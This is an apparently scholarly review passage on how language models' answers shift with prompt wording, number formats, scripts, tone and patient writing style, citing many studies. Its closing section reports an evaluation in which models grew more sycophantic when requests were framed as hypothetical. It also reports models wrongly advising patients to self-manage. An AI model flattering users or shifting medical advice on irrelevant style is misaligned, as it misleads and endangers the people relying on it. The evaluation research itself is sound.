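Six of the seven models were two to four times as sensitive to the prompt on texts the students disagreed about as on texts they agreed about. Mistral-7B, the oldest, was about equally unstable on both. For the other six, the extra instability on disputed texts accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the total. The unexplained share, 57 to 76%, may be an overestimate, because three people can agree on a text that a fourth would read differently.

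A model can also change its label for a disputed text when the prompt stays the same. Nakamura and colleagues ran each model ten times on each text, with the same prompt and random sampling. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once for 41% of the texts that divided the students and 11% of the others. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern, but the other four models showed no clear difference. For some models, the two labels seem to be close in probability when a text is disputed, so a new prompt or chance can change the result.

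Clearer rules helped people and most of the recent models. For a study of records from international crises, Nakamura and colleagues wrote more detailed instructions with explicit rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the newer models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the students. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

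These results can't show how much of the sensitivity to punctuation comes from ambiguity. Leaving out a definition or a rule can change what the labels mean, so a model that changes its answer may be responding sensibly. A test of ambiguity's effect would keep the instructions complete, change only the separators or capitals, and compare disputed texts with clear ones.

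## Numbers written in different ways

Numbers allow a stricter test of sameness than words do. People can disagree about whether a reworded question still means the same thing, but three quarters of a litre is exactly 0.75 litres, and 8,230 is exactly 8.23 × 10³. Researchers can therefore change the digits, the notation or the script and work out for certain whether the correct answer has stayed the same.

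### When the separator decides the value

The value of a written number can depend on the writer's convention. In Britain and the United States, "4.359" is a little more than four. In Germany, where a point separates the thousands and a comma marks the decimals, it is four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine. Nearby numbers sometimes show which convention the writer used. In the sum "922.436,38 + 4.359", the first number makes sense only in the German convention, so the second must be 4359 and the total is "926.795,38". Someone who read the second number as just over four would get "922.440,739". When "4.359" appears without context, neither a person nor a model can tell which value the writer meant.

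Translators have to convert these separators, and small models do so unreliably. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) had five models with up to about 8 billion parameters translate sentences between English and German, and gave each number one point for the right value and one for the right format. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92% on numbers translated into German and 88% on numbers translated into English. The weakest, a small model built for translation, scored 22% and 37%. Adding a reminder of both conventions to the prompt raised the average score for dates, times and numbers across all models from 50.3% to 53.3%, which was not statistically significant by Kaye's threshold.

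Scoring software can misread separators too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a program that deleted commas and treated every point as a decimal point. It read the Greek answer "114.200" as 114.2 instead of 114,200 and marked it wrong, and it turned "3,5" into 35 instead of 3.5. This affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers, but it penalised models for writing numbers the way Greek readers expect.

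For some tasks, the form of a number matters as much as its value. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) notes that replacing Eastern Arabic digits with Western ones may keep the meaning of a formula but doesn't preserve the document. An archivist who wants a faithful copy would count the replacement as an error, even though it is only a surface change to someone who wants the sum worked out.

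### The same quantity in several notations

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, avoided the problem of conventions by using notations that are unambiguous in English. A program generated 3,600 short word problems with exact answers and restated many of them with fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units, such as centimetres for metres. If $z_g$ is the model's answer to version $g$ of a problem and $y$ is the correct answer, the model passes the two tests when

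$$\text{correctness: } z_g = y \text{ for every } g, \qquad \text{invariance: } z_g = z_h \text{ for every } g \text{ and } h$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a problem is invariant but not correct. This happened in at most 0.3% of problems, so nearly all failures were answers that differed between versions or replies the software couldn't read.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each open-weight model lost when the notation changed. A negative number means a gain. Each figure is based on 1,000 problems. The two rows for Qwen3.5-9B show the same model compressed to different degrees.

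| Model | Number words | Percentages | Fractions | Scientific notation | Smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | −0.4 | 7.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 11.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 28.1 |

Writing numbers as words barely lowered accuracy, but the test included only "two" to "twelve", always in the same kind of problem. Fractions were harder for every model except GPT-OSS-20B. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's loss in accuracy on scientific notation came from replies cut off at the length limit. Without those replies, its accuracy was 98.6% with the stronger compression and 99.6% with the weaker.

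The prompt asked for a number, but the marking software didn't recognise answers such as "1.494 × 10⁴". As a result, measured accuracy on scientific notation was only 0.5% to 34.7% in the first round of marking. After Atta-Duncan corrected the software, accuracy was 88.6% to 99.6%.

Mistral's accuracy really did fall when problems used smaller units. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered "3630 meters". Of its 301 wrong answers with smaller units, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. Older models had similar trouble, and *NUMCoT* (2024) reports that most errors in converting between numerals and number words came from misjudging a number's magnitude. But changing the units here changes more than the text's form, because the question still asks for metres and the model has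 to convert the result.

The share of problems that a model answered correctly in every version ranged from 84.8% for Mistral to 98.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. Disagreement between notations rarely meant that a model had answered the usual version wrongly. In a smaller test of 1,200 sets of three versions, the models gave differing or unusable answers in 122 sets, and only one of those revealed a real error. However, the problems were easy, so there were few errors to find.

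### Digits from other scripts

Losses are much larger when the digits themselves change. The number 1729 is १७२९ in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 arithmetic problems, with numbers of up to eight digits, in 20 scripts besides the usual Western digits. They focused on four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B.

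The models could usually read the numbers. On average, they named the script correctly 94 to 96% of the time and converted the numbers into Western digits 77 to 92% of the time. The clearest failure was with Osmanya, a rare script for Somali, which several models confused with Osage, a script for a North American language. But when the models had to calculate with these numbers, their accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87% on average.

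The arithmetic prompts required the answer in the original script, while the conversion task always ended in Western digits. A model could read १७२९ correctly, do the sum and still fail by writing the result in the wrong digits, so the results don't show that models can read the digits but can't calculate with them. *KhatianDoc* (2026) shows how common this kind of error can be. When GPT-4o mini transcribed Bengali land records, it wrote Western digits in 97 of 107 documents, although the prompt used Bengali ones, and the scoring counted those numbers as wrong whatever their value. The losses that Reddy and colleagues measured therefore combine reading, calculating and writing. The Chinese problems also changed more than the digits, since they spelled numbers out with characters for units such as "hundred" and "ten thousand".

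Reddy and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which factors affected accuracy. One was the number of tokens per digit. Llama-3.3 stores up to three Western digits in one token, but a digit from a rare script takes up several bytes, and a tokenizer that has seldom seen it may need more than one token for it. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and $k$ the number of tokens per digit, the estimate is

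$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{other factors} - 0.198\,k$$

Each extra token per digit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{-0.198}$, or about 0.82, so a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would drop to 45% with one extra token per digit.

The script mattered far more. With the number of tokens held equal, switching to Perso-Arabic digits, the least harmful script in the regression, would reduce a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 22%. A likely reason is that these scripts are rare in the training data. In samples from four large text collections, an average of 72% of digits were Western, 12% Perso-Arabic and 9% Devanagari, and no other script made up more than 1.4%. The regression understates the worst cases because it left out Gemini and five of the scripts for having too few correct answers.

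Telling the models which script they were reading did not noticeably help. They did better when the word for the operation, such as "divided by", was in a language that uses the script. The most effective prompt was entirely in that language and listed the Western equivalent of each digit. It multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise the 22% in the Perso-Arabic example to 33%. The list helped even though the models could already convert most of these digits when asked to do only that.

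### Commas, points and spaces inside a number

In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept Western digits and changed only the separators. The table lists their six conventions and how common each was among the formatted numbers in the same text collections. As an example, the last column uses their regression estimates to give the expected accuracy with each convention for a model that gets 80% right with the first one.

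| Example | Where people use it | Share of training text | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | United States, Britain | 63.3% | 80% |
| 922 436.38 | Russia, Ukraine | 8.3% | 60% |
| 922'436,38 | Switzerland | 2.1% | 53% |
| 9,22,436.38 | India, Bangladesh | 9.5% | 51% |
| 922 436,38 | France | 10.2% | 48% |
| 922.436,38 | much of Europe, Latin America | 6.6% | 29% |

Much of the difficulty was in formatting the answer. When Reddy and colleagues accepted answers in any format, most of the large models handled formatted numbers nearly as well as plain digits. Accuracy fell when the answer had to use the same separators as the question. Explaining the separators in the prompt barely helped, but including two solved examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60%.

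The hardest convention reverses the American roles of the comma and the point, so points separate thousands and a comma marks the decimal. Reddy and colleagues point out that groups of digits separated by points often appear in training data as internet addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which nobody does arithmetic with. But ambiguity may matter more than rarity, because the Swiss apostrophe is rarer still and reduced accuracy less, and nobody would mistake it for a decimal point. With the hardest convention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mostly failed by giving a wrong value rather than a wrong format. Misreading a separator would cause such errors, but so would ordinary calculation mistakes.

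Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with all the formatted numbers. Reddy and colleagues suggest that its tokenizer contributed, since Gemini was the only one of the four large models to make every digit a separate token. But that can't be the main reason, because Qwen3-4B does the same and performed best among the small models they tested, at a level comparable to the large ones.

The familiar commas can even improve accuracy, which in some of the large models matched or exceeded the result for plain digits. A likely reason is that they change how the tokenizer groups the digits. Without commas, Llama-3.1 cuts a number into groups of three from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". A person would group it from the right, as in 1,000,000. Zheng and colleagues compared the two groupings on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Here is one of their sums:

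| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 · 207 · 991 · 3 | 8 · 492 · 079 · 913 |
| Second number | 487 · 727 · 848 · 2 | 4 · 877 · 278 · 482 |
| Total | 133 · 693 · 583 · 95 | 13 · 369 · 358 · 395 |

When digits are grouped from the right, the last token always counts units, the one before it thousands and the next one millions, so the sum can proceed one group at a time. For example, 913 + 482 gives 1,395, so the last group of the total is 395 and 1 carries over. When digits are grouped from the left, the value of a group depends on how many digits follow it, and the groups of an eleven-digit total don't line up with those of the two ten-digit numbers. Grouping from the right raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training or any change to the characters in the prompt.

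### What the hidden states reveal about size

We can't tell from a wrong answer whether a model misjudged the size of a number or judged it correctly but failed to use that judgment. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" (The first number is 570.) Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from Llama-2-7B to Qwen3-8B, answered 50 to 70% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

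Yuchi and colleagues then trained a probe on the small models' hidden states at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. The probe was 93.5% to 98.9% accurate, depending on the model. The hidden states therefore contained information about the comparison even when the model's answer was wrong.

The two kinds of score come from unequal conditions, though, because the probe learned from 8,000 comparisons while the models saw only one solved example in the prompt. Llama-2-7B copied the position of the correct answer in that example. It always chose the second number when the example's larger number came second, and always chose the first when the researchers swapped the example's numbers. After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 comparisons, the seven models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. The average reached 95% when the training also rewarded hidden states from which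 a probe could read the comparison.

Yuchi and colleagues tested whether the probe did the comparing itself, by subtracting one stored size from the other. They had probes estimate each number separately and then compared the estimates. That method did no better than chance when the two numbers were very close. In four of the seven models, the probe trained directly on comparisons did much better on close pairs, which suggests that those models had already made the comparison. This doesn't show that the models use that comparison when they answer, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on GPT-4.1.

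### Whether 570 and 5.7 × 10² share a code

Yuchi and colleagues report in a footnote that a probe trained to read the sizes of numbers in either ordinary decimals or scientific notation works poorly on the other notation. If the model represented a number the same way in both, the probe would be expected to work on both. They measured success with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the numbers' sizes (on a logarithmic scale) that the probe accounts for. For Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations scored more than 0.998. One trained only on decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals.

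A simplified example shows why the high figure doesn't establish a shared code. Suppose the hidden state consisted of two numbers, and the model stored a size $x$ as

$$h_{\text{decimal}} = (x, 0), \qquad h_{\text{scientific}} = (0, x)$$

A probe that adds the two entries would read both notations perfectly, so training on both would give an $R^2$ of 1. But a probe trained only on decimals would use only the first entry, which holds nothing for numbers in scientific notation. If the model stored $x$ in the same place for both notations, a probe trained on either one would transfer perfectly to the other. The real results fall between these extremes, so the hidden state holds the number's size under both notations, but the two codes seem to overlap only in part. This could help explain why models that compare two ordinary numbers without error do so badly when one of them is in scientific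 notation.

However, the poor transfer may be partly due to the probe. Among ordinary decimals, longer numbers are usually larger, so a probe could learn to rely on length, which is a bad guide to size in scientific notation. Probes can fail to transfer even within a single notation. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on numbers in natural sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the arithmetic prompts worked poorly on sentences.

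Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found in *The Representational Geometry of Number* that numbers keep stable relations to one another across tasks, while each task has its own subspace, a separate set of directions in the hidden state. Notations might work the same way, sharing a meaning but having separate codes. For example, 570 might lie between 560 and 580 in each notation, but along different directions. This remains a guess, because the study compared tasks rather than notations.

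### A code made of digits

An earlier study suggests that part of the code is organised by digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that when models add several numbers incorrectly, the result often has one wrong digit rather than being slightly too high or too low. If the correct total is 833, Llama 3 8B is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. They trained probes to place each digit $t$ of a number on a circle:

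$$\mathrm{circle}(t) = \bigl(\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)\bigr)$$

The ten digits are arranged around the circle like hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. Reading each digit from its position on the circle recovered the whole number 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. When Levy and Geva instead used one large circle for the whole number, they recovered it less than 1% of the time.

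The researchers also changed the digit code while Llama 3 8B was answering "375 + 0 =" and similar sums, to see whether the answer would change to match. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle adds 5 to it, wrapping around after 9, so moving the middle digit of 375 should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half, so it does use the digit code but probably uses other information too.

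This kind of code suits whole numbers in the usual notation. In 5.7 × 10², the 5 and 7 aren't in the hundreds and tens places, so the model has to use the exponent to put them there. Number words may be easier, since Levy and Geva found signs that probes trained only on digits also work on them. That would fit the tiny losses from number words in the newest test, though that test used different models. Štefánik and colleagues recovered between five and eight of the words "one" to "ten" in five models, but they trained those probes on the other number words, so the result doesn't show that "seven" and "7" share a code.

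Repeating patterns like these circles do not prove that a model has a usable code for numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every model they examined. The same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. To test whether the patterns were useful, Fu and colleagues trained probes to predict the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. The probes worked well on a small transformer but did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text. When they replaced the numbers in the transformer's training text with random ones of the same overall frequency, the patterns survived but the probes fell to chance. A model evidently has to be trained on numbers in meaningful contexts to learn a code it can use.

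### 911 as a quantity and as a string

Digits can stand for a quantity, as in "911 people attended", or form a sequence of symbols, as in "call 911". As a quantity, 911 is close to 910, but 910 can't replace it as a phone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, investigated how models combine the two readings. They asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999.

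The ratings were compared with two measures of distance. Numerical distance gave less weight to a fixed gap between large numbers than between small ones. Edit distance counted the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. For example, turning 100 into 200 takes one replacement, but turning 199 into 200 takes three. On average, numerical distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone for 21%, and the two together for 73%.

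Context changed the balance between the two readings, but both remained. When Marjieh and colleagues labelled the numbers as integers in code notation, as in `int(911)`, the share that edit distance alone explained fell to 16%. When they labelled them as strings, as in `str(911)`, it rose to 31%.

Similarity ratings have no right answer, and a person might also think that 100 resembles 200. Marjieh and colleagues therefore gave the models a choice with a clear answer. A chemist needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and has test tubes at 685 and 791. The second is much closer in value, but the first differs from the target in only one digit. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

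## Tone, politeness and writing style

No calculation can settle whether a change of tone preserves a message's meaning. "What is 12 times 6?" has the same answer however rudely someone asks it. But a patient who writes "I think I may have a rash" and one who writes "Oh god, I've got a rash!" might reasonably get different advice.

The two cases differ in whether the tone helps a reader find the right response. If $c$ is what the message states, $\tau$ is its tone and $y$ is the right response, the tone is irrelevant when

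$$P(y \mid c, \tau) = P(y \mid c)$$

A reader who knows the content of a multiple-choice question learns nothing more about the right answer from its tone, because the correct option is fixed. With a patient's message, the tone may help the reader choose the right response, because the reader doesn't know how ill the patient is and has to judge from the message.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real message, but researchers can show both versions to competent readers, such as doctors, and see whether their responses change. If a model changes its answer when those readers do not, or changes it in the opposite direction, it has probably made an error.

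### Four points on fifty questions

The best-known result on politeness comes from a small experiment in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). It tested ChatGPT-4o on 50 four-option questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and history, each written in five tones. Very polite versions began with phrases like "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and very rude ones with phrases like "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", while neutral versions had no added phrase. The model answered every version ten times. Its average accuracy rose from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude.

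With 50 questions, each one is worth 2 points, so the whole difference between very polite and very rude comes to two questions. Yet the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if tone had no effect, was so small that it rounded to zero. The reason is the choice of test, a paired t-test, which calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference between two tones, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of independent comparisons. Dobariya and Kumar used the ten runs as their independent comparisons. But every run contained the same 50 questions, and the scores hardly varied. The very polite prompts scored either 80% or 82% every time.

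Suppose the rude phrase made the model get two particular questions right in every run and changed nothing else. The difference would be exactly 4 points each time, so $s$ would be zero and $t$ would be infinite. This would be excellent evidence that the phrase affects those two questions, but hardly any evidence that it would help with others.

To find out whether rudeness helps in general, researchers have to treat each question as an independent unit and count how many change in each direction. Two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance, like two coin tosses landing the same way. Even if every change went in the same direction, at least six questions would have to change for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

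Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer study, also called *Mind Your Tone*. ChatGPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones, a difference of a fifth of a question. It scored lowest with neutral prompts, at 80.4%. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, but the original result needs no special explanation if it depended on two questions.

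### Larger tests of politeness

The 2026 study also used 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, and added two more extreme tones. The sycophantic prompts told the model it was never wrong, and the threatening ones said the user would destroy it if it made a mistake. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Sycophantic | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
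|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave practically identical answers in all ten runs, which left no variation between runs to test. Dobariya and Kumar therefore compared its answers question by question, which is the better method. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that three tones were significantly worse than neutral. The model answered a net 59 fewer questions correctly with flattery, 38 fewer with threats and 22 fewer with very rude phrases. On the smaller set, the same model had done better with very rude phrases (92%) than with neutral prompts (84%), which suggests that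 50 questions can establish little about the effect of a tone.

Dobariya and Kumar again treated runs as independent for the other three models, but ChatGPT-5-nano's loss after threats is large enough to pass a stricter test. The loss was 11.1 points, or about 63 of the 570 questions. Each question's accuracy can change by at most 100 points in either direction, so the standard error across all the questions can't be more than about 4.2 points. The loss is over two and a half times that maximum.

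The smaller differences are less certain. ChatGPT-4o answered about 12 fewer questions correctly with threats than with neutral prompts. That would be convincing if 12 answers became wrong and none became right, but if 60 became wrong and 48 became right, it could easily be chance. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered seven or eight more questions correctly with threats. For that model, Dobariya and Kumar also report a significant effect of tone in 39 of the 57 subjects, but each subject had only ten questions. In the most sensitive subjects, accuracy varied by 18 to 23 points, or about two questions.

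They suggest that tone may influence how much a model reasons before it answers, and that threats may make ChatGPT-5-nano spend effort checking for misuse. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times, which varied by up to 40% between tones, but call the explanation speculative. A simpler possibility is that threats led ChatGPT-5-nano to refuse some questions or reply with something other than an option letter, which the software would also count as wrong.

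*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested ChatGPT-4o on 570 questions and found nearly the same accuracy for two of the friendlier tones. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 88.63% with sycophantic prompts and 88.47% with very polite ones, a difference of about one question.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects. It used very polite, neutral and very rude prompts with phrases from the original 50-question study, and paired the results by question. Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons with the other two tones, better in 5 and equally well in 4. The 36 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same questions and each result for very rude prompts is compared with both other tones.

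Cai and colleagues made 54 comparisons within single subjects and found only four significant differences, all in philosophy or law. At the usual 0.05 threshold, without correction, about 2.7 of the 54 would be significant by chance. The strongest evidence comes from combining subjects. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.94 percentage points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones on the 1,015 humanities questions, a difference of about 20 questions. The published confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.0015, which remains significant after correction for all 18 combined comparisons.

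Other studies don't show that one tone is best either. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 prompts in three languages and found that the effect of politeness depended on the language and the model. Llama was the most sensitive, with a range of 11.5% between tones. Dobariya and Kumar also describe an earlier study by Yin and colleagues (2024) with eight levels of politeness. In that study, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B did worse with the rudest prompts, but GPT-4 had its lowest score (73.86%) and its highest (79.09%) at two neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale.

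There is no good evidence that rudeness or politeness generally improves answers, but there is good evidence that flattery, threats or insults can lower the accuracy of some small models. These losses are real errors, because the correct option is the same in every tone. None of the politeness results cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Advice to patients

Medical messages are a harder case, because the writer's tone might reflect their condition. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of change to patients' messages. They used 61 artificial cancer cases, written by GPT-4 and paired with patients' questions, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions that depend on the patient's sex.

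Llama-3-8B swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain words such as "maybe" and "sort of", or added colourful language such as "wow" and "really". Simple software made the other five changes. It replaced full stops with exclamation marks, inserted typos or extra whitespace, or put the whole text in lowercase or capitals.

GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med then gave advice on each message three times. Llama-3-8B recorded whether the replies recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician, or using a resource such as a laboratory test. To allow for randomness, Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the change they saw when they resent the original message.

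The table shows the results for advice to manage the problem at home, in percentage points above that baseline. The last column uses only cases where clinicians had supplied an answer (80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the forum questions), so its values can be slightly higher than those in the column before it.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
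|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The paper's figure of 7 to 9% counts changes in both directions, though MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes it as an increase in advice to self-manage. Changes towards self-managing rose by about 5 points on average, and wrong changes of this kind rose by about 4. When patients used uncertain language, less than a third of the extra changes were towards self-managing, so the models apparently often became more cautious.

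More patients were wrongly told to stay at home, but overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other answers must have improved. The errors are still harmful, because missed illnesses usually do more damage than needless visits.

After most changes to the text, the models' advice on whether to visit a clinician varied more for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly advised women not to go. Advice on managing at home varied more for men, but incorrect changes in that advice again affected women more. With extra whitespace, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

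After the researchers removed gender from the text, there were also gaps between patients a model guessed to be women and those it guessed to be men. Even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so these groups reflect what a model associates with each gender more than the patients' actual gender.

The results of an additional test at temperature 0, where randomness should not matter, are hard to reconcile with the main results. In the text, advice on the original messages is assumed to have changed 0% of the time, but the table lists 24%. Colourful language had the largest effect in the main test, but at temperature 0 it scored only 25.5% on managing at home, compared with 32.5% for swapped gender.

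In a separate test, the four models diagnosed 1,333 cases from medical examinations and dermatology. Changes such as typos, capitals and swapped gender lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average, whether the models read a case description, a conversation or a summary. Because the correct diagnosis stayed the same, this drop in accuracy is clearer evidence of error than a change in advice.

### Whether medical readers changed their advice

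*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on 800 original and edited cases. Three medical students from a pool of 36 read each case and answered the same three yes-or-no questions about managing at home, visiting a clinician and using resources. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a larger version of Palmyra-Med also answered these questions.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style. They measured stability with mutual information, which shows how much someone's answer to the original tells us about the answer to the edited version:

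$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the yes-or-no answer to the original and $b$ is the answer to the edited version. The students had higher mutual information in nearly every comparison, which the researchers take as a sign of more stable decisions.

But mutual information doesn't measure stability. A model that answers "no" to every message, original or edited, never changes its advice, yet its mutual information is $\log 1 = 0$, the lowest possible value, because $P(a,b)$, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are all 1 for "no". A model that reversed every answer when the message was edited could get the highest. Most of the models tested here almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended further resources, so their mutual information would have been low even if their answers had hardly changed.

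Other figures in the same study suggest that the students did respond to colourful language. For the cancer cases, the students' majority answer about managing at home matched the models' majority answer for 38% of the original messages and 94% of the colourful ones. For the forum questions, agreement rose from 54% to 84%.

Three of the four models recommended managing at home in almost none of the cancer cases, so they had little room to change, and most of the difference must have come from the students. If the models' majority answer was always "no", the students recommended managing at home in about 62% of the original cancer cases and only 6% of the colourful ones. Gourabathina and colleagues also attribute the increased agreement mainly to fewer recommendations to manage at home and more use of resources.

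The models' response to colourful language looks worse when compared with the students'. The students seem to have treated "wow" and "really" as reasons for more care, whereas the models in *The Medium is the Message* more often recommended staying at home when a patient's language was colourful. The comparison is uncertain because the two studies used different ways of asking for advice, and because Llama-3-8B, which wrote the colourful versions, may have made some symptoms sound worse.

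Tone can be hard to separate from content even in a careful edit. In one of the original messages in *The Medium is the Message*, the patient reports having developed a rash, while in the uncertain version the patient only thinks they have. A clinician who asks to see the rash before giving advice has read the new message correctly. Agreement between students and models also rose for uncertain language, from 38% to 54% for the cancer cases, but the increase was not significant.

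The students are also an imperfect standard. Agreement among them was only 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some apparent changes may be differences between students. Edits that barely affected the models also strongly influenced the students. When GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation and then a summary, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often. The summary may have left out or played down something important, or the students may have trusted a calm account too much.

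The strongest evidence of error in the clinical studies comes from the simplest edits. Adding whitespace or putting the text in lowercase or capitals changed the models' advice on managing at home by 5 to 6 points more than resending the original did. Capitals might suggest alarm, but lowercase gives a doctor no obvious reason to send someone home. Medical students have not yet read these versions, and the models tested, GPT-4 and the Llama 3 family, are old by the standards of late 2026.

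### Tests of honesty and lawbreaking

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers and users would want, for example by being honest. Their results may also depend on the wording of the prompts. One small project in 2026 sorted prompt changes into levels, from formatting and typos up to tone, sentiment and framing. Its researchers expected changes at the higher levels to have larger effects, and stronger models to be less sensitive to prompt changes.

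They tested 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, for dishonesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and attempts at harmful persuasion. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, and other language models judged the replies. No level of change had a consistently larger effect than another, and a change that made one model behave worse often had no effect on another or made it behave better.

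The test was probably too small to detect such patterns. It used only seven original prompts (two for dishonesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy). The researchers ran each variation four times, so in the tests with yes-or-no scores, a single different reply changed the result for that prompt by 25 percentage points. On the sycophancy test, results for nearly all the models changed more when the researchers reworded the prompt than when they repeated the original, but the direction of the change varied.

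Presenting the request as hypothetical was the only edit with a consistent effect, and it made the models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in weaker models, mostly because of the older Llama models. But this edit is one of the least likely to preserve meaning. Someone who asks "Suppose I quit my job, would that be brave?" has not said that they plan to quit, and a thoughtful friend might answer more freely than if the person had already written a resignation letter. A higher sycophancy score could reflect misplaced praise, or a judge that didn't take into account that the question was hypothetical.

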